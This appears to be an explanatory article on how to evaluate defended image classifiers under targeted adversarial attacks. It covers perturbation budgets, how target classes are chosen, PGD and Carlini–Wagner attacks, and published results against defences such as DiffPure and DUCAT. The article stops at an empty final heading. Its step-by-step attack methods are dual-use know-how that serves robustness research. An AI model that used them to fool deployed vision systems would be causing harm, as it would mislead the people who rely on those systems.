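# Evaluating Defended Image Classifiers Under Targeted Adversarial Attacks

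## Classifiers, targeted perturbations and defences

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes a picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label. An attack meant to get a photograph of a dog labelled "ostrich" fails if the classifier labels it "cat". The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies these as "evasion" attacks, meaning that the attacker alters only the input to a model that has already been trained. Researchers have proposed defences since the first of these attacks appeared in 2013, but many of those defences later failed.

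### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Image files store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most software then divides by 255 so that the values lie between 0 and 1.

Most tests use one of two collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 consists of pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and 10,000 of them are reserved for testing. ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph comes to 150,528 numbers. Evaluators often use only a sample of ImageNet. For example, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) drew 1,000 images at random in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*.

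The network turns this list into one raw score per class, the logit, written z. The class with the largest logit becomes the label. To get something that looks like a probability, the network passes the logits through the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and pᵢ is the confidence score for class i. For example, with only three classes and logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship, softmax gives 86.7% cat, 11.7% dog and 1.6% ship. If an attacker can lower the cat logit by 1.5 and raise the dog logit by 1.5, softmax gives 71.5% dog and 26.3% cat, and the predicted label changes to dog. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them.

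### How small is small

Call the original image x and the change δ, so that the attacked image is x + δ. Two ways of measuring δ dominate the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

The first, l-infinity, is the largest change to any single number. The second, l2, is straight-line distance, which can be small whether a few numbers change a lot or many change a little. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also count altered pixels, and they concede that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

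The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest distance the attacker may use. The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in l-infinity, which lets the attacker move each number in the image up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may end anywhere from 0 to 11, because values in a valid image cannot be negative. The attacker may change every number in the image.

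An l2 budget is harder to picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255 gives an l2 distance of 1.74. Real attacks stay below that. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured about 1.08 for images attacked at this budget. On a 224-by-224 photograph, the same 8/255 permits an l2 distance of 12.2, so an epsilon is nearly meaningless without its distance measure and image size.

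In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input numbers, to explain why a 3% change can be enough to make a classifier label a dog as an ostrich. The attacker moves every number by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative. This raises the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With ε at 8/255 and m at 0.01, the score rises by about 1 on a CIFAR-10 picture and by about 47 on the larger photograph. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and the fast attack they built on that assumption succeeded.

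Random noise has no such effect, because its influences on the classifier's output mostly cancel out. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports 51% accuracy on handwritten digits with so much added noise that people could hardly read them. Deliberately chosen perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Perturbation budgets also have a sensible upper limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly.

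### The two goals

Write C(x) for the label the classifier gives to x, y for the true class and t for the target class. The goals are then:

Untargeted: C(x + δ) ≠ y

Targeted: C(x + δ) = t, where t ≠ y

In both cases ‖δ‖ must be at most ε and x + δ must remain a valid image. An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class has a larger logit than the true class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the target class has the largest logit of all. For example, if an attack meant to get a cat picture classified as "dog" gets it classified as "ship" instead, it fails as a targeted attack but would succeed as an untargeted one.

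The earliest formulation was targeted. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change, measured in l2, that would make the network output a chosen label. They illustrated the result with assorted perturbed photographs, all of which AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled "ostrich". Later researchers more often ask whether a successful perturbation exists within a fixed budget ε, which is true exactly when the smallest successful perturbation is no larger than ε.

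To withstand every untargeted attack on an image, a classifier must withstand targeted attacks towards every wrong class, of which there are nine on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Withstanding attacks towards a single target is therefore a much weaker result, and the choice of target can make a defence look better or worse than it is.

The meaning of "targeted" also varies between papers. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the word for a run that steers towards a chosen class but counts any misclassification as a success. This is a reasonable way to search for untargeted failures, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker gets the chosen label.

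### Kinds of defence

An evaluation always tests the whole defended classifier, including any processing of the image before it reaches the network and of the output afterwards. Defences are usually divided into certified ones, which come with a proof, and empirical ones, which have so far held up under attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the proofs often require too much computation to be practical. The meaning of "stopping" a targeted attack depends on the kind of defence.

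Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training set. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a nested problem,

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L for its error on an image. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training against it. In 2017 this gave a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images attacked at 8/255; with ordinary training the same design reached 95.2% on clean images. The numbers are old, but the method has lasted, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still ranks adversarial training and its variants as the strongest of the empirical defences. Stopping an attack here is simple to describe: the perturbed image goes in untouched and the true class comes out.

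Input cleaning, or purification, puts a second model in front of the classifier to remove the perturbation. The preferred choice is now a diffusion model, which adds random noise to the image and then removes noise step by step, using what it has learned about natural images. The defence stops the attack if the classifier gives the cleaned image its true class. Liu and Wei found that cleaning moves attacked images further from the originals, so any protection it gives does not come from restoring the original image. In one typical setting, the l2 distance from the originals was 1.08 before cleaning and 3.64 afterwards.

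Randomised inference makes the system behave slightly differently on every run, for instance by resizing the image at random or adding noise inside the network. The same attacked image may then be classified as "cat" on one run and "dog" on the next, so a defence's success has to be measured by how often it stops the attack over repeated runs. Evaluators need to decide beforehand whether an attack counts as successful if, for example, the target class appears in 2 runs out of 100. Diffusion purifiers are also randomised. Liu and Wei found that the purifiers' internal randomness affects the cleaned image about 170 times as strongly as small differences in the input do.

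Detection and rejection defences use a detector to examine each image and can refuse to classify it. A targeted attack succeeds only if the image gets past the detector and the classifier assigns it the target class. A system that refused every image would stop every attack, so Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, want evaluators to show how accuracy on clean images falls as the detector becomes stricter.

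Certified methods supply a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image. Cohen and colleagues developed a version called randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Its guarantee holds with a very high probability that the user sets. If the certified label is the true class, no attack within the budget can succeed, whatever its target. The method reduces accuracy. Their ImageNet classifier had certified correct labels for 49% of images at an l2 budget of 0.5, and it labelled only 67% of clean images correctly.

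### Finding and not finding

A classifier is robust on an image if C(x + δ) = y for *every* δ within the budget, so one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of robustness. A counterexample is easy to check by subtracting the original image, confirming that the difference is within ε, and running the defended classifier to see its label. A randomised classifier needs to be run many times. How the attacker found the image doesn't affect whether the counterexample is valid.

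A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. At 8/255, each number in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, so the picture's 3,072 numbers allow about 10 to the power 3,780 different images. An attack examines perhaps a few thousand. It searches far better than chance because it follows the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. But it can still get stuck or start in a bad place, or the defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial images. Cohen and colleagues write that the most one can say after a failed attack is that "a specific attack was unable to find any". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

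Every measurement of robustness made by attacking a classifier is therefore an upper bound. If an image counts as broken once any attack has broken it, trying another attack can only lower the number of surviving images or leave it unchanged. A high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues note that the standard procedure can't show which.

Defences normally prove weaker than their first evaluations suggest. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner built better attacks that succeeded on 100% of images. DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Two later groups attacked it more carefully and got about 46%. A third group held the randomness fixed, so that the attacker could work against an unchanging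 system, and got 16.8%. Researchers still disagree about whether fixing the randomness is fair to the defence, but the 46% result does not depend on it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

The same caution applies to new results. *TARO* (2026) proposes a new diffusion purifier and tests it with DiffBreak, an attack built for this family of defences. DiffBreak makes broad, smooth changes to the image rather than fine-grained ones. Two standard purifiers fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while the new one kept 90.1%. The 0.0% results are settled, at least for the images tested and the kind of change DiffBreak may make, but a stronger attack could still lower the 90.1%.

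A certificate proves that an image is safe within the budget, but a failure to certify doesn't show that the image is vulnerable, because most practical methods are conservative and sometimes fail to certify an image that no attack could break. This leaves many images that no attack has broken and no proof covers, and for most empirical defences these images account for all of the reported robust accuracy.

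## Stating the claim and choosing the target classes

Developers of a defence can describe almost any result as a success unless they state beforehand what would count as a failure. To do that they need a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal and knowledge, and how much of the image the attacker may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that a robustness claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If the claim "this classifier resists adversarial attacks" has no limits, anyone can refute it by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. But if the developers may add limits afterwards, they can rule out each successful attack as it appears, so nobody can ever refute the claim.

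### A claim that can fail

For a CIFAR-10 defence, a refutable claim might read:

> An attacker who knows everything about the defended classifier except its random draws, and who may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, cannot make it mislabel more than 40% of the 10,000 test images.

To refute this, another team has to produce 4,001 images that stay within the budget and get a wrong label. Images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack count towards the 4,001, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged. Some researchers attack only images that the classifier already labels correctly, so developers should say which convention they use.

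A targeted claim also needs a rule for choosing targets. For example, the developers might draw a target for each image at random from the nine wrong classes, and claim that the attacker can't make the classifier output that target on more than 5% of the images. They should publish the targets they drew, since another team's draw could be easier or harder.

Attackers also have to respect the stated limits. If the developers claim robustness up to an l2 distance of 1.5, an attack that exceeds that distance doesn't refute the claim, even if it stays within some small l-infinity budget. Carlini and colleagues still consider such results useful, because they may show that the defence has little practical value.

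The attacker's goal depends on what the classifier is for. The makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, which is a targeted threat with one true class and one target class. Someone who wants to know how a vision system behaves in the worst case has no reason to favour one wrong label over another, and should state an untargeted claim.

### Why the attacker knows the defence

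A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters. A black-box attacker lacks some of this knowledge and may only be able to submit images and see the classifier's outputs. A defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle of 1883, standard in cryptography, that the method may be public as long as the key is secret. A defender may therefore keep some secrets, but they should be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each image meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the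 observed one.

In one recent experiment, hiding a classifier's class names did little to protect it from a targeted attack. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a single perturbation that an attacker can add to any image to push it towards a chosen class. They needed no access to the network under attack, only the names of its classes, a public set of images and CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. To test whether an owner could block the attack by hiding the class names, they replaced the names with vaguer descriptions, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane". The targeted success rate fell by less than five percentage points.

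Some developers test only against attackers who don't know that a defence exists. Carlini and colleagues call this a bare minimum that gives no evidence of robustness to later attacks, because existing attacks were tuned against older defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) supports this view. It examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Attacks designed for these defences broke six completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's own developers had set.

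### Three possible labels

After a targeted attack, the classifier may output the true class, the target class or a third class, such as "ship" for a cat picture when the target is "dog".

If the developers claim that the classifier stays correct under attack, the defense succeeds only when the classifier predicts the true class. If they claim only that the attacker can't choose the label, the defense also succeeds when the classifier predicts a wrong class other than the target. The second claim is much weaker, and readers can easily mistake it for the first when a paper reports only how rarely the attacker reached the target.

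Xu and colleagues tested three defences that are applied when the classifier is in use, without retraining it. DiffPure is the diffusion purifier described earlier. IG-Defense changes the activity of important neurons, and TPAP adds a counter-perturbation meant to cancel the attacker's. The table gives the results on attacked ImageNet images with "hen" as the target. The third-class column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

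| Defence | True class | Target class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 27.4% | 18.7% | 53.9% |
| IG-Defense | 31.3% | 11.2% | 57.5% |
| TPAP | 5.2% | 0.6% | 94.2% |

TPAP looks like the best of the three defences by targeted success, which it cut from 70.6% to 0.6%, but it is by far the worst at preserving the true class. It labelled slightly fewer of the attacked images correctly than the undefended network, which got 7.5% right. It mostly replaced the attacker's label with a different wrong label. It also cut accuracy on clean images from 69.8% to 32.4%. Xu and colleagues did not adapt their attack to any of these defences, so all three might do worse against an attacker who knew about them.

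Whether predicting a third class is good enough depends on the use. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car and an altered stop sign. If the car detects the attack and discards the image, it still doesn't stop where it should. A third label such as "speed limit" wouldn't make it stop either.

Systems that answer in free text need further categories. Xu and colleagues showed 100 attacked images to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It named only the target class for 52%, both the target and the true class for 28%, only the true class for 16% and a third class for 4%. They counted the first two groups as successes and reported an 80% success rate. Counting only the first group would have given 52%, so evaluators should choose the rule before they see the results.

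### Stronger for the attacker, weaker for the defender

The target is always a wrong class, so every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack. An attacker who can make the classifier output any chosen label has therefore shown more than one who can only cause mistakes.

For the defender, resisting a targeted attack is the weaker claim, because a classifier that resists one target may still give any of the other wrong labels. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) concludes that a defence shown to resist only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as an alternative to attacking towards every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. It takes less computation but is often less accurate.

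One reason to prefer targeted tests on ImageNet is that many of its 1,000 classes are almost the same. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, pointed out that an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. They wanted "more interesting mistakes", such as a dog labelled as an airplane, so they targeted the class that the network considered least likely. Athalye and colleagues made the same argument, using the example of a German shepherd and a Doberman. They used untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they attacked 1,000 images with randomly chosen target classes.

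Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) then applied this argument to a defence in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Their method trains a network to give similar logits to a clean image and its attacked version. Citing Athalye and colleagues, they reported only targeted results on ImageNet. Four of their eight attacks aimed at random classes and four at the least likely class. They also trained the network only on targeted attacks. By their measurement, 27.9% of images kept their true class at a budget of 16/255.

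Engstrom and colleagues, whose own targeted attack left only 0.6% of images correctly classified, replied that the recommendation applied to people evaluating attacks, not to training a defence or showing that one is secure. The original paper supports this reading, because Athalye and colleagues add in the next sentence that the harder task for a defender is to show robustness to untargeted attacks.

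The reply seems right. A test with only targeted attacks leaves out serious mistakes as well as often harmless ones, such as confusing two breeds of dog. An attacker aiming for "teapot" doesn't search for a perturbation that would turn the dog into an airplane. Kannan and colleagues did count labels that were neither correct nor the target against their defence, which is stricter than counting only hits on the target, but their attacks produced such labels only by accident.

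Similar classes also make the attacker look weaker in targeted tests. When Xu and colleagues targeted "hen", it was the top label on an average of 67.1% of images but among the top five on 95.4%. Some of the misses were probably classified as similar birds, such as "rooster" and "partridge". A more direct remedy would be to run untargeted attacks and score similar classes as one, so that any dog breed counts as correct for an image of a dog.

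### Four ways to pick a target

Write pᵢ(x) for the confidence score of class i on the clean image. The common rules are:

- **Random:** draw t uniformly from the wrong classes.
- **Runner-up:** take the wrong class with the largest pᵢ(x).
- **Least likely:** take the class with the smallest pᵢ(x).
- **Every wrong class:** run a separate attack for each.

A random target gives a fair estimate of how well an attacker does when aiming for an arbitrary class. On ImageNet, that class is usually quite unlike the true one. The least likely class is usually even less similar, so reaching it is good evidence that an attack is strong, but failing to reach it is weak evidence that a defence works. The runner-up is usually the easiest single target because the classifier already ranks it just below the true class.

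In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) measured how the choice of target affects two black-box attacks on an undefended ImageNet network. SimBA changes the image one small pattern at a time, and Square Attack tries random square patches. Runs with a target ended at any wrong label, so the results show how well each target guides a search for mistakes. With random targets, SimBA succeeded on 14% of 100 images and Square Attack on 53%. When the target was the class the network ranked second on the clean image, they succeeded on 79% and 96%. Without a target, they succeeded on 43% and 81%.

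The untargeted figures come from runs of 10,000 steps, and the targeted ones appear to come from runs of 15,000. The extra steps explain part of the runner-up's advantage, but not all of it, because Square Attack without a target reached only 85% in 15,000 steps. The longer runs also make the failure of random targets more striking. Tariolle and Yger's explanation for the runner-up's advantage is that these untargeted attacks only lower the score of the true class, so the search drifts between wrong classes, while a nearby target keeps it moving in one direction.

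This advantage may not carry over to defended networks. On two adversarially trained networks, Tariolle and Yger found no significant difference between untargeted attacks and attacks with well-chosen targets. For most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or had still not succeeded when it ended, which left few cases where a well-chosen target could help. The test covered only 50 images and did not include random targets.

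Attacking every wrong class avoids the choice, at a price. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 require 90,000 attacks, while a sample of just 1,000 ImageNet images requires 999,000. Carlini and Wagner summarise such results in three ways, all named from the attacker's point of view:

- **Average case:** the target is a random wrong class.
- **Best case:** attack every wrong class and report the easiest.
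- **Worst case:** attack every wrong class and report the hardest.

As an invented example, suppose the smallest l2 changes that make a classifier label a cat picture as each of the other CIFAR-10 classes are 0.20 for dog, 0.30 for frog, 0.35 for deer, 0.40 for bird, 0.45 for horse, 0.60 for truck, 0.70 for ship, 0.75 for automobile and 0.80 for airplane. The best case for the attacker is 0.20, the worst case is 0.80, and the average is about 0.51. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker succeeds in the best case, fails in the worst case, and succeeds for five of the nine possible targets if the target is chosen at random. An evaluator could therefore report this picture as broken, safe or 56% vulnerable by changing only how the target is chosen, with the same attack and classifier.

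The attacker's best case is the relevant test of a claim that the classifier stays correct, because a single reachable wrong class refutes the claim. If the classifier already mislabels 20% of clean images, the best-case attack needs no change to those images. The worst case tests whether the attacker can get every label and so control the output completely.

On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner saved time by attacking 100 random targets per image and taking the easiest and hardest of those. For an image with one wrong class that is much easier to target than the rest, a sample of 100 out of 999 has only a 10% chance of including that class. If ten classes are that easy, the chance of including at least one is about 65%. Adding the few highest-ranked wrong classes to the sample takes little extra computation and should catch many of the easy targets that a random draw misses.

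### The same attack, from 95% to 15%

The choice of target can matter more than the choice of network. Xu and colleagues tried their transfer attack with five targets on CIFAR-100, which has small images like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The table shows how often undefended networks gave the target label. ResNets are common convolutional networks, and ViTs (vision transformers) process an image as a sequence of patches. The last column is the average over seven families of networks.

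| Target | ResNet | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 95.3% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| Tiger | 87.0% | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| Motorcycle | 82.4% | 90.2% | 86.5% |
| Cup | 65.3% | 97.9% | 78.7% |
| Road | 14.6% | 93.1% | 40.5% |

An evaluator who tested only "road" as the target class on an undefended ResNet could report that 85% of targeted attacks failed. The same attack reached "road" 93.1% of the time on ViTs, so evaluators can't use one list of difficult classes for every network.

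Xu and colleagues used class number 8 as the main target on each of their datasets. On CIFAR-100 that class is "bicycle", the easiest of the five targets on average, so their headline result of about 94% for this dataset is flattering. There is no sign that they picked it for that reason, and they report the other targets in an appendix. Their budget was also large, at 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10.

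On ImageNet, the attack produced the label "labrador retriever" only 23.0% of the time on average, against 64% to 70% for the other four targets. Xu and colleagues suggest that some classes depend on colours or other broad features that a perturbation can't easily reproduce. Some images may also have been classified as similar dog breeds instead, since "labrador retriever" was among the top five predictions for 63.4% of images.

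### A defence tested by target rank

Morimoto and colleagues examined how the choice of target class affects a defence that tries to recover the true class. Their method takes an image that a detector has marked as adversarial and attacks it again, lowering the score of its current label until the label changes. It then takes the new label as the answer. The idea is that many attacks stop as soon as they cross the boundary of the true class, so a small change should return the image to that class.

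The method recovered the true class for more than 90% of images under each of seven untargeted attacks. Morimoto and colleagues then tested targeted attacks aimed at the classes that the network ranked second to fifth on the original image. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues changes the image in one step, while Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that works. Each recovery rate is based on 1,000 images on which the attack had succeeded.

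| Target's rank | FGSM: recovered | FGSM: l2 size | Carlini–Wagner: recovered | Carlini–Wagner: l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 95.7% | 1.06 | 99.7% | 0.16 |
| 3rd | 27.0% | 6.08 | 94.5% | 0.21 |
| 4th | 15.2% | 8.55 | 91.5% | 0.24 |
| 5th | 12.2% | 9.18 | 87.7% | 0.27 |

With FGSM, most of the fall comes between the second and third ranks, where the perturbation becomes almost six times as large. From the third rank down, every FGSM perturbation is well above 1.74, the largest l2 distance possible at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Much of the fall therefore reflects very large changes to the image, which a defender with an ordinary budget could fairly exclude. The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack are a better guide to the effect of rank and show a loss of 12 percentage points.

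Morimoto and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. A third class's region may lie between those of the target and the true class, so the image lands there on its way back. Or the target and true regions may touch, but the second attack pushes the image in the wrong direction.

The runner-up class is usually the best target for finding mistakes, but it is the attacker's worst choice against this defence. An evaluator who always targeted the runner-up would have seen recovery rates of 95.7% and 99.7% and missed the weakness. The experiment also left out CIFAR-10's lower-ranked targets, which go down to the tenth rank. The attacks used a software library's default settings and were not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could continue perturbing the image after it reached the target class, so that a small push would no longer return it to its original class.

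### Dummy classes and the wrong success criterion

A targeted or untargeted attack can also fail because it has the wrong objective. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this problem in tests of DUCAT, a defence that pairs every real class with a "dummy" class. A CIFAR-10 network with this defence has 20 outputs instead of ten. The network is trained to label a clean image of a cat "cat" and an attacked one "dummy cat". In use, the system converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

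With K real classes, let y + K be the dummy partner of the true class y. A standard untargeted attack tries to achieve

z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ < 0

so that some other output beats the true class. But the dummy partner is one of those other outputs. Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 6 for dummy cat and 3 for dog, with everything else lower. The formula gives 4 − 6 = −2, and the attack counts as a success. The final label is still "cat". The correct condition is

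max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max over i ∉ {y, y + K} of zᵢ < 0

which here gives 6 − 3 = 3, a failure. The defence's training makes the dummy class the easiest way to satisfy the first condition, and so a standard attack heads straight for it. A targeted attack needs the same correction, because it succeeds if either the target class or the target's dummy partner has the largest logit.

DAWA lowers the logits of the true class and its dummy partner together, putting more weight on whichever is larger. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most affected version of the defence had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Untargeted DAWA reduced this to 32.01% using 100 steps, compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack. A 1,000-step version that adds targeted attacks reduced it to 29.52%.

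The paper's abstract attributes the whole fall from 58.61% to 29.52% to DAWA without separating its untargeted and targeted versions. In the results table, the untargeted attack with the corrected criterion accounts for 26.60 of the 29.09 percentage points, and the targets and extra steps together add only 2.49. The caption of the first figure instead gives 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% under untargeted DAWA and 26.42% with targets for the same defence. The table's numbers are safer to quote because they match the main text. Both sets show that AutoAttack greatly overestimated the defence's robustness, but in the figure's numbers the targets and extra steps add 9.18 points.

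Targets seem to matter more when there are more classes. Across three versions of the defence, the longer attack lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.8 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.6 to 6.0 points on CIFAR-100. Yu and colleagues also changed the number of steps, so some of the extra drop may come from the longer search.

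## Building an attack on the whole defended classifier

Given a target class and a perturbation budget, an attacker has to find a perturbation. Most strong attacks do this by following the classifier's gradient. Many defences make that gradient useless, so evaluators put much of their effort into recovering a usable gradient for the whole defended classifier.

A classifier with four pixels and two classes is small enough to attack by hand. Call the pixels a, b, c and d. The score gap is the target class's logit minus the true class's logit:

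gap = 3a − 2b + c − 4d + 0.6

The classifier outputs the target class when the gap is above zero. All four pixels in the original image are 0.5, so the gap is −0.4 and the classifier outputs the true class.

### Targeted projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the attack that Mądry and colleagues built into adversarial training. The targeted version works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
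2. Compute a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the target class t, and take its gradient. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L = −log p_t, where p_t is the target's confidence score.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Project the result, meaning that any value outside the budget or the range 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest allowed value.
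5. Repeat from the second step.

In one line, with Proj for the projection:

x ← Proj( x − α · sign(∇L(x, t)) )

Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel with weight 1 moves as far as a pixel with weight 4. This is the best use of a step under an l-infinity budget, because moving a less important pixel a shorter distance doesn't let any other pixel move farther.

The table follows the attack on the four-pixel classifier with a budget of 0.05 and steps of 0.02.

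| Step | a | b | c | d | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.45 | +0.09 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 |

The second step would have moved pixel a to 0.57, but the projection returned it to 0.55. The final image is the best possible at this budget, because it moves every pixel by 0.05 in its best direction, which adds 0.05 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 4) = 0.5 to the gap. The smallest successful change is just over 0.4 / 10 = 0.04 per pixel.

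A deep network's gradient changes with the input, so attackers take many small steps. They also try several random starts in case the search gets stuck from one of them. For a linear classifier, one large step would work just as well because the gradient is the same everywhere. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences on web-shop pages, uses targeted PGD with steps of ε/8 for the first 40 rounds and ε/16 after that.

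### Raising one score or lowering another

Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same search when there are two classes, but they differ when there are three or more. In the earlier example, a cat picture has logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship, which softmax turns into probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. An untargeted attack tries to increase −log p for "cat", while an attack targeting "ship" tries to decrease −log p for "ship". The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each logit.

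| Search | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from cat | −0.13 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Towards ship | −0.87 | −0.12 | +0.98 |

The untargeted search pushes mainly towards "dog", the runner-up, and would rarely end at "ship". The targeted search raises the score for "ship" and lowers the scores of its rivals in proportion to their probabilities. If "dog" became the most probable class halfway through, the search would switch to pushing mainly "dog" down.

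Targeted and untargeted searches also fail at different points. When a classifier is almost certain of the true class, the gradient of the untargeted loss nearly vanishes, and limited numerical precision can round it to zero. The gradient of the targeted loss is close to full strength at the same point, because the target's probability is near zero. This is one reason to run targeted attacks even when a defense claims robustness to untargeted ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that a targeted attack, or a series of attacks towards different targets, is sometimes easier to formulate than an untargeted one.

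### The Carlini–Wagner margin loss

Carlini and Wagner avoided the softmax by working directly with the logits. Their loss is

f(x) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t , −κ )

The inner part is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. For the cat picture and the target "ship", it is 5 − 1 = 4, and it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. The constant κ (kappa) sets how far ahead the target should finish. At κ = 0 the loss stops decreasing once the target leads, while a larger κ favors a more confident mistake.

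PGD uses whatever the budget allows, while Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest perturbation that works. Their l2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where c weighs reaching the target against keeping the change small. If c is too small the attack never reaches the target, and if it is too large the attack rushes there and makes an unnecessarily large change. They ran a binary search for the smallest c that succeeds. To keep pixel values valid, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w.

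On the four-pixel classifier, the smallest l2 change moves each pixel in proportion to its weight: a by +0.040, b by −0.027, c by +0.013 and d by −0.053. Its length is 0.073, compared with 0.080 for moving all four pixels by 0.04. However, the change to d exceeds an l-infinity budget of 0.05, while moving every pixel by 0.04 stays within it.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on handwritten digits with random targets. Attacks using the logit margin always reached the target, at an average l2 distance of 3.47. Those using cross-entropy also always succeeded, but at an average distance of 4.35, about 25% larger. Three losses computed from the softmax probabilities did worse in the results table, with success rates of only 44% to 55%, although Carlini and Wagner describe cross-entropy as the worst of the seven. The target's probability barely changes near the original image, so a loss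 built on it has little gradient for the search to follow.

They also rounded every image to whole pixel values from 0 to 255, as an image file requires. Their perturbations were so small that rounding could make the attack fail. When it did, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again. Evaluators should therefore test the saved file.

### A rounding defence that looks perfect

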